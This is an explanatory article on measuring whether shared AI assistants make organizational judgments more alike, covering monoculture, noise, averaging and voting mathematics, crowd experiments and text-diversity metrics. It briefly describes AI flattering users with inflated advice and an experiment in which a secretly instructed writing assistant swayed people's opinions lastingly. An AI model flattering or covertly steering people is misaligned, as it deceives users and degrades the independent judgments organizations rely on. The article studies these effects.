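# Measuring whether AI assistants narrow the range of judgments in organizations

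## What it means for judgments to narrow

Organizations ask groups of people to settle questions on which competent people can differ, such as which research proposal to fund, how long a project will take, or what illness a patient has. Their answers are judgments, which include ratings, forecasts, diagnoses, critiques and recommendations. Many people now consult an AI assistant before making these judgments, often the same one their colleagues use, and researchers have begun to measure whether this makes their judgments more alike.

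Suppose four committee members score research proposals from 1 to 10. Each reads alone and, before scoring, asks the same assistant how well the applicants' method has worked elsewhere. The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) would allow this. It forbids reviewers to have an AI system assess a proposal, summarize it in place of reading it, or draft the review, but permits them to search for information on the topic and to polish their language. If the assistant tells all four that the method has a poor record, they share a premise without having discussed the proposal, and each may score it a point lower. The chair cannot tell from four matching reviews whether the members reached that view separately or took it from the assistant.

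The spread of a committee's judgments is how far apart its members are on the same case. Narrowing is a fall in that spread or in the number of distinct views among the members. Counting distinct views matters when judgments are written as text. If four reviewers used to raise nine different objections between them and now raise four, their judgments have narrowed, whatever their scores. Agreement alone doesn't show narrowing, since the members may always have agreed, but most committees start far from agreement. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, examined 2,267 applications to two British research councils and found an average rank correlation of 0.24 between reviewers and 0.38 between panel members. A correlation of 1 would mean that two people ranked the applications in the same order, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated.

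In the research literature, homogenization means that different people's outputs become more alike, whether in prose style or in decisions. Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Monoculture does not necessarily narrow judgments, because people can ignore the advice or ask for different things. Groups also narrowed their judgments long before they had software. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the strategy professor Olivier Sibony, Sibony imagines three colleagues forecasting inflation. The boss speaks first, and the others gradually converge on the boss's figure.

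### Wording, ideas, verdicts and errors

Convergence is easiest to see in wording. According to Nature Asia, Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and had three language models rewrite thousands of them, and their findings suggest that such rewriting could hide clues to a writer's identity and personality. Two reviewers who polish their reviews this way can sound like the same person even when one gives a proposal a 3 and the other gives it an 8.

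When AI models polish a text, they can also change its meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked three models to revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The meaning shifted even when they requested only grammar fixes. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for such cars. The corrected version dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country was unready only until it could introduce them efficiently.

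Ideas, which here means the considerations people raise, can converge while verdicts still differ. For example, two reviewers may list the same strengths and weaknesses but weigh them in opposite ways. Reviewers can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. One may give a 6 because she admires the method but distrusts the budget, while another gives a 6 because he trusts the budget but doubts the method. If the panel discusses their reasons, it still has two views to work with.

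For verdicts, Abdulhai and colleagues ran a second study, in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness and 55 of them had an assistant available. Extensive use went with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. (Participants chose for themselves how much to lean on the assistant, so part of that difference may come from the kind of person who leans on it.)

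Errors need more care. Suppose, unrealistically, that someone knows a proposal's true merit to be 6, and compare some invented scores.

| Situation | Four scores | Average | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Assistant gives sound advice | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Assistant gives flattering advice | 7, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Assistant lifts every score by one point | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 7 | 6 |

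Sound advice and flattering advice narrow the committee's judgments by the same amount, but flattering advice leaves a shared error of two points, the part of an error that members have in common and that averaging cannot remove. Raising every score by one point creates a shared error without any narrowing, so someone who tracked only the spread would miss it. This could happen in practice, since Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI-generated reviews at a large machine-learning conference gave scores one point higher on average than human reviews did, though whether that is an error depends on whether the human reviewers had been too harsh.

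### From shared algorithms to chat assistants

Concern about narrowing judgments began with software that ranks people. Farmers who plant a single crop can lose all of it to one pathogen, and computer-security researchers had long compared networks of identical machines to this kind of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a monoculture can do damage even without a shock such as a pathogen.

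In their model two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use a common algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the runner-up on a list its competitor has already used. Had it used its own evaluator, it would have brought a fresh opinion to the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is some better algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt even though they would hire better people on average if neither did. (An algorithm far enough ahead of the humans escapes the trap. A perfect ranking would hand the two firms the two best candidates.)

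*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, shifted attention to the people being judged and to "outcome homogenization", in which the same person gets the same result from many decision-makers. Chat assistants then spread, with more than a billion weekly users by a count Abdulhai and colleagues cite, and the question came to apply to essays, reviews and advice as well.

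The 2021 result applies only partly to chat assistants. In the model, the algorithm's ranking settles the decision and is identical for both firms. A chat assistant gives text to a person who then decides, and that text varies with the phrasing of the question and with chance. The original claim has also been challenged, in part by Raghavan himself. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They grant some force to the objection that independent assessors collectively bring more information, if the shared algorithm is no better than each assessor it replaces. But an algorithm that combined all their assessments could do as well or better, if one could be built in practice. For a related hiring market, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss and finds no grave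 risk to overall welfare.

### How an assistant could narrow judgments, or widen them

Judgments narrow most simply when people get their facts and framings from the same source, as the committee's question about the method shows. People who would once have read different papers or asked different colleagues now start from the same summary, with the same omissions. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) compare this to experiments on shared memory, in which people who recall events together reinforce the details someone mentions and forget the rest. They expect assistants to amplify the effect across millions of users.

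People also anchor on the first figure or phrasing they see, which pulls their own answer toward it. Sourati and colleagues note that writers often accept a suggested continuation because it seems "good enough" instead of composing their own. Because of this risk, the ERC rules forbid an AI-generated first draft of a review even if the reviewer later rewrites it. An assistant should have a weaker pull than a boss who speaks first in a meeting, because it lacks the boss's power. But its influence is harder to detect, since reviewers who received the same opening suggestion in private hand in reviews that look independent, while everyone in the meeting knows that the boss spoke first.

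Buying assistants from several vendors may do less to prevent narrowing than hoped, because rival models tend to give similar answers. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reviews studies that found this for open-ended questions. The three models that edited the student essays came from different companies, and all of them pushed the essays in the same direction.

An assistant's influence can also last after people stop using it. *AI与人* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a feature in *Nature*, describes an experiment in which researchers secretly instructed a writing assistant to favour or oppose social media. The assistant swayed what people wrote, and a survey some weeks later still found an effect on their opinions. An office assistant has no such instruction, so the experiment is better evidence that a slant can persist than of how much persists in ordinary work. People who never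 use the assistant may shift as well. Sourati told USC Dornsife that he would feel pressure to align with those around him if they all thought and spoke in a certain way. Nobody knows how large these effects are over years, and Sourati and colleagues say that long-term studies are lacking.

Assistants can also widen judgments, most obviously by raising considerations from outside a person's specialty. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) reports a field experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, working on real product problems with or without AI. Without AI, research staff leaned toward technical proposals and commercial staff toward commercial ones, while with AI both groups produced balanced proposals. Judgments therefore widened within individual proposals, which drew on a broader range of considerations, but narrowed across people, because the two professions'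 proposals became more alike. That narrowing is a problem for a firm that relies on its engineers and marketers to disagree.

Judgments can also narrow for a good reason when a group pools what its members know, since people who see more of the relevant facts may well agree more afterwards. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), an experiment with 414 participants, found that an assistant that facilitated the whole group was best at bringing out information about the correct candidate. In half of the groups it facilitated, two or three participants had access to all of that candidate's exceptional attributes.

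Two theoretical papers suggest that AI's effects depend largely on how people use it. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) argues that AI makes knowledge within a field more uniform, which also makes it easier to recombine with knowledge from other fields if people use AI in a way that takes advantage of this. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models repeated exchanges between writers and an assistant. Shared assistance may make each writer easier to understand while reducing diversity across the population, but a personalized assistant can preserve that diversity under some conditions.

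### Is disagreement a resource or a defect?

In a March 2026 review article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani describe differences in language, perspective and reasoning as the source of a group's collective intelligence. A language model learns the patterns in its training text, which overrepresents dominant languages and outlooks, and later training on human ratings tends to reduce variety further. When people use the model's output, it shapes how they express themselves and enters the next model's training data. A tool that helps each user could therefore leave the group with fewer ways of approaching a problem.

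They cite a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page for the claim that groups of people who reason differently "consistently outperform" groups of the most able individuals, though the paper's title has the weaker "can outperform". Much of their other evidence concerns what models write, or the style and ideas of people who write with them, and little concerns professionals scoring the same case. They also concede that diversity makes coordination harder and that some standardization helps.

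The 2021 book *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, starts from the opposite concern, that judgments vary too much. In WBUR's *How To Cut Through The 'Noise' That Hinders Human Judgment* (2021), Kahneman defined noise as "unwanted variability in judgments that should be identical". When an investment firm asked its analysts to value the same company, any two valuations differed by 44% on average. Sibony and Sunstein's summary of the book, also titled *Noise*, describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years. A magazine article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, again titled *Noise*, describes a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial firm, received two very different quotes, and took the business to a competitor.

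Organizations rarely notice how much their professionals' judgments differ, Sibony told WBUR, because a judge never hears what sentence another judge would have given the same defendant. If those differences are unwanted, an assistant that made the judgments more alike might help both the professionals and the people they judge.

The two camps are closer than they look. Kahneman and Sibony's advice is to collect judgments independently and only then average them, and a shared assistant consulted beforehand undermines precisely that. They also recommend algorithms, which remove noise by giving the same answer to the same input, while granting that an algorithm may bring in a systematic bias. (A chat assistant does not even fully deliver the consistency.)

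They do conflict over one kind of noise. Some noise comes from the occasion, as when judges sentence more harshly on hot days, and that variation doesn't make a group's judgments better. Some comes from one rater being more generous than another across the board. But Sibony and Sunstein say the largest source is often what they call pattern noise, in which two judges would rank the same ten defendants differently because their values, preferences and tastes differ. That individuality is very close to what Sourati and colleagues want to protect.

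Whether an organization should want less variation in judgments depends partly on how many people judge each case. A defendant usually faces one judge, so the sentence depends on which judge is assigned. When four reviewers assess a proposal, their judgments can be combined, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

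## When less spread helps a group and when it harms it

How much those errors cancel follows from a little algebra. Suppose several people estimate something that has a true value, such as how many days a project will take, and the group's answer is the average of their estimates. Write x for one person's estimate, m for the group's average and t for the truth. A person's error is the distance from their estimate to the group's average plus the distance from that average to the truth:

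x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

Squared, the right-hand side becomes (x − m)² + (m − t)² + 2(x − m)(m − t). Now average over everyone in the group. The last term disappears, because the amounts by which some people lie above the average exactly balance the amounts by which others lie below it. What remains is the variance of the estimates, which is the average of (x − m)², plus the group's squared error, (m − t)². So:

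group's squared error = members' average squared error − variance of their estimates

Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem. It holds for any set of estimates, even if the members copied one another. Variance is a measure of spread and can't be negative, so the group's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error.

Under the identity, a larger variance means less group error if the members' own errors stay the same, but whatever changes the variance usually changes those errors too. Suppose a project will take 100 days and five colleagues estimate 70, 90, 100, 115 and 135. An assistant then suggests a figure, and everyone moves halfway to it.

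| Situation | Estimates | Average squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70, 90, 100, 115, 135 | 490 | 486 | 4 |
| Assistant suggests 115 | 92.5, 102.5, 107.5, 115, 125 | 193.75 | 121.5 | 72.25 |
| Assistant suggests 100 | 85, 95, 100, 107.5, 117.5 | 122.5 | 121.5 | 1 |

Both suggestions cut the variance by three quarters, but one made the group's squared error 18 times as large while the other cut it to a quarter. A fall in spread therefore cannot by itself show harm.

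The suggestion of 115 also improved three of the five individual estimates. Any suggestion between about 60 and 136 would have lowered the colleagues' average squared error, but only one between 94 and 102 would have lowered the squared error of the group's average. That average was off by just two days because the high and low guesses nearly cancelled, so only very accurate advice could have improved it. Everyone could therefore truthfully report that the assistant tends to improve people's estimates, even as the figure the firm relies on gets worse.

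If the firm averages all five estimates, the suggestion of 115 made its estimate less accurate. If it instead asks whichever colleague is free, much as a defendant faces a single judge, the suggestion helped, because the firm's expected squared error is then the members' average, which fell from 490 to 193.75.

### How many judgments a group has

A single case can't reveal whether people share their errors, since five people may all overshoot by chance. Over many cases an analyst can compute the error correlation, r. It is 0 if one person's errors tell you nothing about another's, and 1 if their errors rise and fall together. If n people have equally large errors and every pair has the same correlation, the average of their judgments is as reliable as the average of

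n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

fully independent ones. This is the effective number of judgments. Averaging independent errors divides their variance by n, but correlation adds a contribution from every pair of people, and a group of ten contains 45 pairs. Ten people are worth 3.6 independent judgments at r = 0.2 and only 1.6 at r = 0.6. Recruiting more of them hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.2 that ceiling is five, however large the panel. (Pollsters use the same formula to work out how much they lose by interviewing several people in one village.)

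The effective number of judgments does not measure how good each one is, and advice can change both the number and the quality. For example, ten people might make errors that average zero over many cases, with an average squared error of 100.

| Situation | Each person's squared error | Error correlation | Average squared gap between two people | Effective number | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
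| Independent judges | 100 | 0 | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Training makes each judge more accurate | 50 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Judges are no more accurate but share a source of error | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.8 | 55 |
| All move halfway to an assistant as accurate as one judge | 50 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.8 | 27.5 |

The gap between two people's judgments depends on the size of their errors and on how much of those errors they share. On average, the squared gap is twice the squared error times 1 − r, where r measures how much of the error is shared. Training and a shared source of error therefore narrow these judgments by the same amount, but training halves the group's squared error, while the shared source multiplies it by 5.5.

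The assistant in the table makes mistakes unrelated to the judges' own. When each judge moves halfway toward its answer, each judge's squared error halves, but the group's nearly triples. This group of ten would gain from moving halfway only if the assistant's squared error were below 30, less than a third of a typical judge's. Someone working alone would gain if it were below 300. An assistant can therefore be worth having for individual work and still be too inaccurate to consult before a panel votes.

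Like spread, error correlation (r) does not change when an assistant adds a point to every score, so an analyst also has to look at the average error.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, makes the same distinction between spread and error patterns, and uses "diversity" only for weakly correlated errors. Douven asked 15 language models to estimate the probabilities of events that people had bet on in a prediction market, then used a simple statistical procedure to set each model's weight based on 160 older questions. On 94 newer questions, whose outcomes no model could have seen in training, the weighted combination had an average squared error of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a plain average. Models whose errors differed from the others' tended to get more weight (a rank correlation of 0.48), while a model's own accuracy was almost unrelated to its weight (−0.08).

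That is suggestive, but with only fifteen models, a rank correlation of 0.48 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The procedure also gave nine of the models negative weights, so it lowered its estimate when they raised theirs, which no committee chair would do with a colleague's vote. For people, Douven cites a study in which groups with less correlated probability judgments were more accurate, even after accounting for their members' individual accuracy.

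Douven also warns against using the identity as evidence that variety makes groups accurate. The three quantities are tied together by arithmetic, so raising the variance must change at least one of the other two. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* makes the same objection, noting that extra variance may or may not make up for the larger individual errors that come with it. In forecasting data that Douven cites, greater spread went with larger group errors.

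### When the group votes

Many judgments are verdicts, such as fund or reject, and can't be averaged. The classic result for verdicts is the jury theorem, which Nicolas de Condorcet argued for in 1785. According to *When the crowd gets it wrong*, the theorem assumes that one of two options is correct, that members are about equally competent, that they vote independently and that a simple majority decides. If each member is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. When each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 78% of cases in a group of three and 92% in a group of eleven.

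The eleven might instead share an assistant that is also right 70% of the time, all adopting its answer on half of the cases and judging alone on the rest. Each member is exactly as accurate as before, but the correlation between any two votes is now 0.5 and the majority is right in only 81% of cases. Adding members can never raise that figure above 85%, because on half of the cases the group is only as accurate as the assistant. The political scientist Krishna Ladha extended the theorem to correlated votes in 1992 and showed that a majority can still be more reliable than its average member if the average correlation stays below a certain limit.

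The shared assistant also makes agreement weaker evidence that the group is right. Eleven independent members who are each right 70% of the time would all be wrong in about two cases in a million. With the shared assistant, they would all be wrong in 15% of cases.

Healthy panels, however, often disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a user would see a split with at least two advisers on each side. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet the user sees such a split about 61% of the time. The calculation applies equally to human jurors. They propose the term "dissent deficit" for a group that splits less often than independent voting would predict. Easy questions and differences in ability can also produce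 a deficit, so an analyst has to account for those before attributing it to shared errors.

The effect of less spread also depends on the voting rule. Suppose a panel funds a proposal only if all eleven members approve. Independent members would fund just 2% of the good proposals, because at least one member would nearly always get it wrong. Members who shared the assistant would fund 36% of the good proposals, but also 15% of the bad ones, which independent members would almost never fund. The panel would therefore lose most of the protection against bad proposals that it presumably wanted from such a strict rule.

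### Does seeing other people's answers spoil a crowd?

These examples make assumptions about how people respond to advice. Psychologists and network researchers have tested how groups respond to other people's estimates, and they have disagreed for more than a decade about whether seeing those estimates harms the group.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students were split into 12 groups of 12 and sat in separate cubicles. They answered each of six questions five times and earned money for coming close. On two questions they saw no one else's answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's estimates.

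When students could see other answers, their estimates converged strongly, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, so someone consulting the group would have had to include roughly one more estimate on each side to bracket it. The students nevertheless grew more confident. An organization that treats agreement and confidence as signs that a question is settled could be misled by this combination.

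However, the students did learn something from one another, even though the group as a whole did not benefit. By the identity, if variance falls while the group's error stays the same, the members' average error must also fall. A later reanalysis of the data confirmed that their average error fell.

The averages that students saw could also be far too high, because a few guesses were enormous. Switzerland's population density was 184 people per square kilometre, but the first guesses averaged 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which dampens extreme values, as the group's answer, and it came to 132. Seeing an average many times too high would tend to pull students' low guesses up toward the truth. Lorenz and colleagues think this may be why the group's error fell slightly when students saw averages, and say it might not happen with other questions.

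*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) called the finding surprising because earlier research had found that people estimate better after anonymous feedback from a group. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) posed a larger challenge to it in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They asked people recruited online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Participants answered alone and then revised twice. In 13 networks of 40 people each, every participant saw the average of four neighbours' answers. On average, the error of the group's mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and it fell in 12 of the 13 networks.

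Becker's (2018) dissertation *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, which includes this experiment, reports that the spread of estimates in those networks fell by 43%. The group's answer still improved because people who were closer to the truth revised less, even after adjusting for how far their estimates were from their neighbours', and so drew the others' estimates toward their own. Control groups who revised without seeing anyone else's answers showed no significant change in the accuracy of their average.

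In 13 other networks, one randomly chosen person sat at the centre and the other 39 saw only that person's answer. Spread fell by 42%, about the same amount, but the effect on the group's error depended on the central person's estimate. When that estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, the error fell by 43%, and when it was on the other side, the error rose by 19%.

An office assistant is more like that central person than like four neighbours, because many people see its answer and it usually hasn't seen theirs. It may well be more accurate than someone picked at random, which would help, and it may give different users different answers, which would weaken its influence. But the gains in the evenly connected networks came from accurate members sticking to their judgments while others moved toward them, so they are a poor reason to expect a shared assistant to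 improve a group.

Becker argues that Lorenz and colleagues had too little data to detect an improvement, and supports this with simulations based on their published results. But in a second experiment in the dissertation, on financial forecasts, individuals became more accurate while the group's average hardly changed. Becker could not rule out that an effect existed but was too weak to detect.

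The disagreement comes partly from the questions groups were asked. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and 54 tasks. Concentrated influence tended to help when a few people had made wildly high initial guesses, because those guesses dominate a plain average, while a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have made one. When the initial guesses were more evenly distributed, spreading influence out worked better. So there is no general answer to whether influence improves a group's estimates, and an organization would have to test this on its own kind of case. The study covered only numerical estimates with an objective answer, which leaves out much of what committees do.

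### Where there is no true value

Becker separates estimating from solving problems. Two poor estimates may average to a good one if they err in opposite directions, but business plans can't be averaged. Larger groups help with open-ended work because someone is more likely to come up with the best idea. Suppose each of ten reviewers has a 20% chance of noticing a flaw in a plan. If they read independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 89%. If they all rely on the same summary and either all notice the flaw or all miss it, the chance is 20%. This calculation doesn't involve variance, and the result depends on how many different things the group looks at.

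Other judgments have a true value that nobody learns in time. Organizations eventually learn how long a project took, but they rarely learn the merit of a rejected proposal, so they use a substitute, such as a senior panel's verdict. The substitute works only if the panel reached its verdict without the assistant. If the panel asked the same assistant the same question as the reviewers, its verdict contains the same error, and the reviewers will look more accurate than they are.

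The identity also treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. A firm that pays heavy penalties for late delivery may prefer a group whose average estimate is a few days too high to one whose average is closer to the truth but sometimes too low.

Judgments can also differ because people's values differ, which explains part of the pattern noise between judges. If two judges disagree only about how much weight mercy deserves, there is no correct sentence against which to measure their errors, and the average of their sentences is a compromise between their values. If an assistant brings them closer together, we can't tell from the identity or the effective number whether anything has gone wrong. That depends on whether the institution wanted both values represented, and on who, if anyone, decided that the assistant should settle the disagreement.

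## Measuring similarity in texts, ideas and verdicts

An organization has to establish that judgments narrowed before it can ask whether the narrowing did harm. It can compare people's texts, ideas, verdicts or errors. Texts are the easiest to collect but the weakest evidence about judgment. Errors are the strongest evidence, but they can be measured only where someone knows the right answer.

### Texts

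Most studies compare texts with an embedding model, a language model that turns each text into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Texts on similar subjects tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity score of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For n texts, researchers usually average over all the pairs:

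average similarity = sum of the pairs' cosines / (n(n − 1)/2)

The method needs only one text per person and works for millions of texts. But Liu and Shu (2026) point out in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that for a large group, this average similarity is almost exactly the squared length of the group's mean vector. Anything the texts have in common, including a shared topic or a similar length, therefore raises the average.

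Texts can score high on similarity just because they share a topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined answers that 43 language models gave to open-ended prompts. Answers to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief, had a median of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, a threshold that an earlier study had used as a sign of convergence. Reviews of the same proposal will likewise resemble each other even if nobody used an assistant, so their similarity can be interpreted only by comparing it with that of comparable reviews written without one.

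A change of topic can also look like a change in how people think. Liu and Shu tracked two political forums on Reddit through 30 news events. Comments in separate threads became more alike in the week of an event and the week after, but comments within the same thread did not. The effect was gone by the sixth week. An organization can run the same check. If similarity rises across cases but not within them, the rise probably comes from the mix of cases.

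Some embedding models give almost every pair of texts a high similarity score. In the Reddit data, random pairs of comments averaged 0.92 under DeBERTa, a general language model not trained to compare texts, and 0.11 under mpnet, which was trained to do so. When random pairs score 0.92, pairs with similar meanings can't score much higher. Researchers can check for this problem in a few minutes by scoring some random pairs first.

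The effect of text length on similarity scores is harder to spot. In an earlier study, Liu had found that conservatives' comments grew more alike after ChatGPT's release, by 0.008 on the DeBERTa scale, while liberals' comments changed far less. Liu and Shu then cut 20,000 long comments to their first 10 words and to their first 150 words. The average similarity was 0.904 for the short versions and 0.968 for the long ones, a difference eight times as large as the reported rise, although the writers and topics were the same. Conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until 2022, and their similarity had been falling too. When both levelled off, the statistical model estimated a jump in similarity.

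To see how far comment length explained differences in similarity, Liu and Shu replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, from any group and month, and reran the analysis. This placebo reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. On two technical question-and-answer sites, where answers had grown longer, it reproduced the whole apparent rise in similarity after ChatGPT's release. The direction of the bias varies between embedding models, so researchers cannot correct for it by guesswork. The remedy is to compare texts only with others of similar length, average the results, and report the placebo alongside. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies of homogenization, 12 of which compared periods, and could not confirm that any had adjusted the similarity scores for length.

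A popular correction for the narrow band subtracts the average vector from every text's vector and rescales the result to a standard length, but this can distort the comparison. Liu and Shu tried it on 293 short stories from an experiment in which writers who saw an AI-generated idea wrote more similar stories. After the correction, the effect reversed under all three embedding models they used. The AI-assisted stories were close to the average, so subtracting it left short vectors, and rescaling those magnified small differences. It is safer to choose an embedding model trained to compare texts, or to use each text's squared distance from its group's average without rescaling.

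Even a similarity score that works as intended captures only part of what readers notice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected three people's ratings for each of 90 pairs of AI answers. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of similarity in meaning. A method that matches two texts sentence by sentence reached 0.61, and BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, reached 0.54. With 90 pairs, the differences between these correlations are uncertain. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, yet the raters gave it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

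The average over pairs also responds weakly when a varied group loses variety. If many texts fall equally into ten groups with nothing in common, the average dissimilarity is about 0.9. If half of the groups disappear, it is still 0.8. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that would fall from 10 to 5. The analyst puts the similarity of every text to every other in an n-by-n table, with 1 on the diagonal, and divides each entry by n. The table's eigenvalues, written λ, are n numbers that add up to 1 and show how the variation divides among independent directions. Then:

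Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The Vendi score of twenty texts ranges from 1, if they are identical, to 20, if they have nothing in common. That makes it easier to interpret than an average cosine, but bad embeddings distort it too. If twenty texts all have a similarity of 0.92 to one another, which is the average for random comments under DeBERTa, their Vendi score is 1.6. With a similarity of 0.11, the average under mpnet, it is 18.5.

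Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 such measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that varied in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, and how far apart the topics were. They recommend a network-based measure called Graph Entropy, followed by the Vendi score, and advise against averaging over pairs. This is a good reason to report a Vendi score but a weaker reason to drop the average. A committee writes a dozen long reviews, not 10,000 sentences, and the average did noticeably better with one of the other embedding models they tried. Most published results also use the average, so an organization needs it to compare itself with them.

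Measures of word variety need no embedding model. The simplest, the type-token ratio, divides the number of different words in a text by its total number of words. It falls as texts get longer, because words start to repeat. MTLD reduces that problem by measuring how many words a writer gets through, on average, before the ratio drops below a fixed level, usually 0.72. Both describe how rich one text is, and ten reviewers with rich vocabularies may all have the same one. To compare people, an analyst can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* does. If p and q are the shares of each word in two people's writing, and m is the average of p and q, then:

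JS = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often two people use each word. With natural logarithms, it is 0 when they use each word at the same rate and 0.69 when they have no words in common. Two short texts may share few words just by chance, so the analyst should pool several texts per person. The measure suits questions about voice and style, but it treats synonyms as different words and can't show whether two people made the same point.

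Style can narrow while content stays varied. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The two groups had similar Vendi scores under an embedding model for meaning (89.0 for people and 83.8 for language models), but under one built to capture style, the people's score was about twice as high (3.3 against 1.6). If an assistant only polishes people's prose, measures of style should show the same narrowing while measures of meaning hardly move. But polishing can change meaning too, and Abdulhai and colleagues found that language models shifted the student essays further than the students' own revisions did. Counting the ideas before and after the edit would show whether any disappeared.

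### Ideas

To count ideas, someone has to decide which texts express the same one. Usually a coder reads each text without knowing who wrote it or whether an assistant helped, then assigns it to a category. A second coder independently codes a sample of the texts to show how much the categories depend on the coder. A language model can do the coding when there are too many texts for people to read.

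Suppose twenty teams each propose a way to shorten a hospital's waiting times. Before they have an assistant, their proposals spread evenly over ten approaches, with two proposals each. A year later, twenty proposals fall 11, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 over six approaches. The number of unique approaches has dropped from 10 to 6, but that count gives an approach with one proposal the same weight as an approach with eleven. An effective number allows for this, by stating how many equally common approaches would be as diverse as the ones observed. If p is the share of proposals that take a given approach, the two usual versions are:

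entropy measure = exp(−Σ p ln p)

inverse Simpson measure = 1 / Σ p²

| Measure | Ten approaches with two proposals each | Six approaches with 11, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unique approaches | 10 | 6 |
| Entropy measure | 10 | 3.9 |
| Inverse Simpson measure | 10 | 2.9 |
| Largest share | 10% | 55% |

The measures agree when all approaches are equally common. They differ in the second column because they average the shares differently. If each of the twenty proposals is labeled with the share of its own approach, eleven proposals get 0.55, three get 0.15, four get 0.10 and two get 0.05. The ordinary average of these twenty shares is 0.35, and 1 divided by 0.35 is 2.9, the inverse Simpson measure. Their geometric mean, which large values pull up less, is 0.25, and 1 divided by that (before rounding) is 3.9, the entropy measure. Their harmonic mean, which small values dominate, is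 one sixth, and 1 divided by that is six, the plain count of approaches.

The inverse Simpson measure therefore depends mainly on the most common approach. If the two lone proposals had shared an approach, the count would fall from 6 to 5 and the entropy measure from 3.9 to 3.7, but the inverse Simpson measure would fall only from 2.86 to 2.82. Ecologists, who use these measures to count species, call them Hill numbers and write them as (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q)). Setting q to 0 gives the count and setting it to 2 gives inverse Simpson, while the formula approaches the entropy measure as q approaches 1. A Vendi score equals the entropy measure if the similarity between two texts is set to 1 when they share a category and 0 when they don't. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to the other values of q.

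The entropy measure is a sensible default because it weights each approach by its share. The plain count matters more when one rare objection could expose a fatal flaw, but the count depends heavily on the number of texts. Ten proposals drawn at random from the original twenty would cover only 7.6 approaches on average, even though nobody's thinking had changed. When groups differ in size, the analyst should draw many random subsets from the larger group, each the size of the smaller group, and average their counts.

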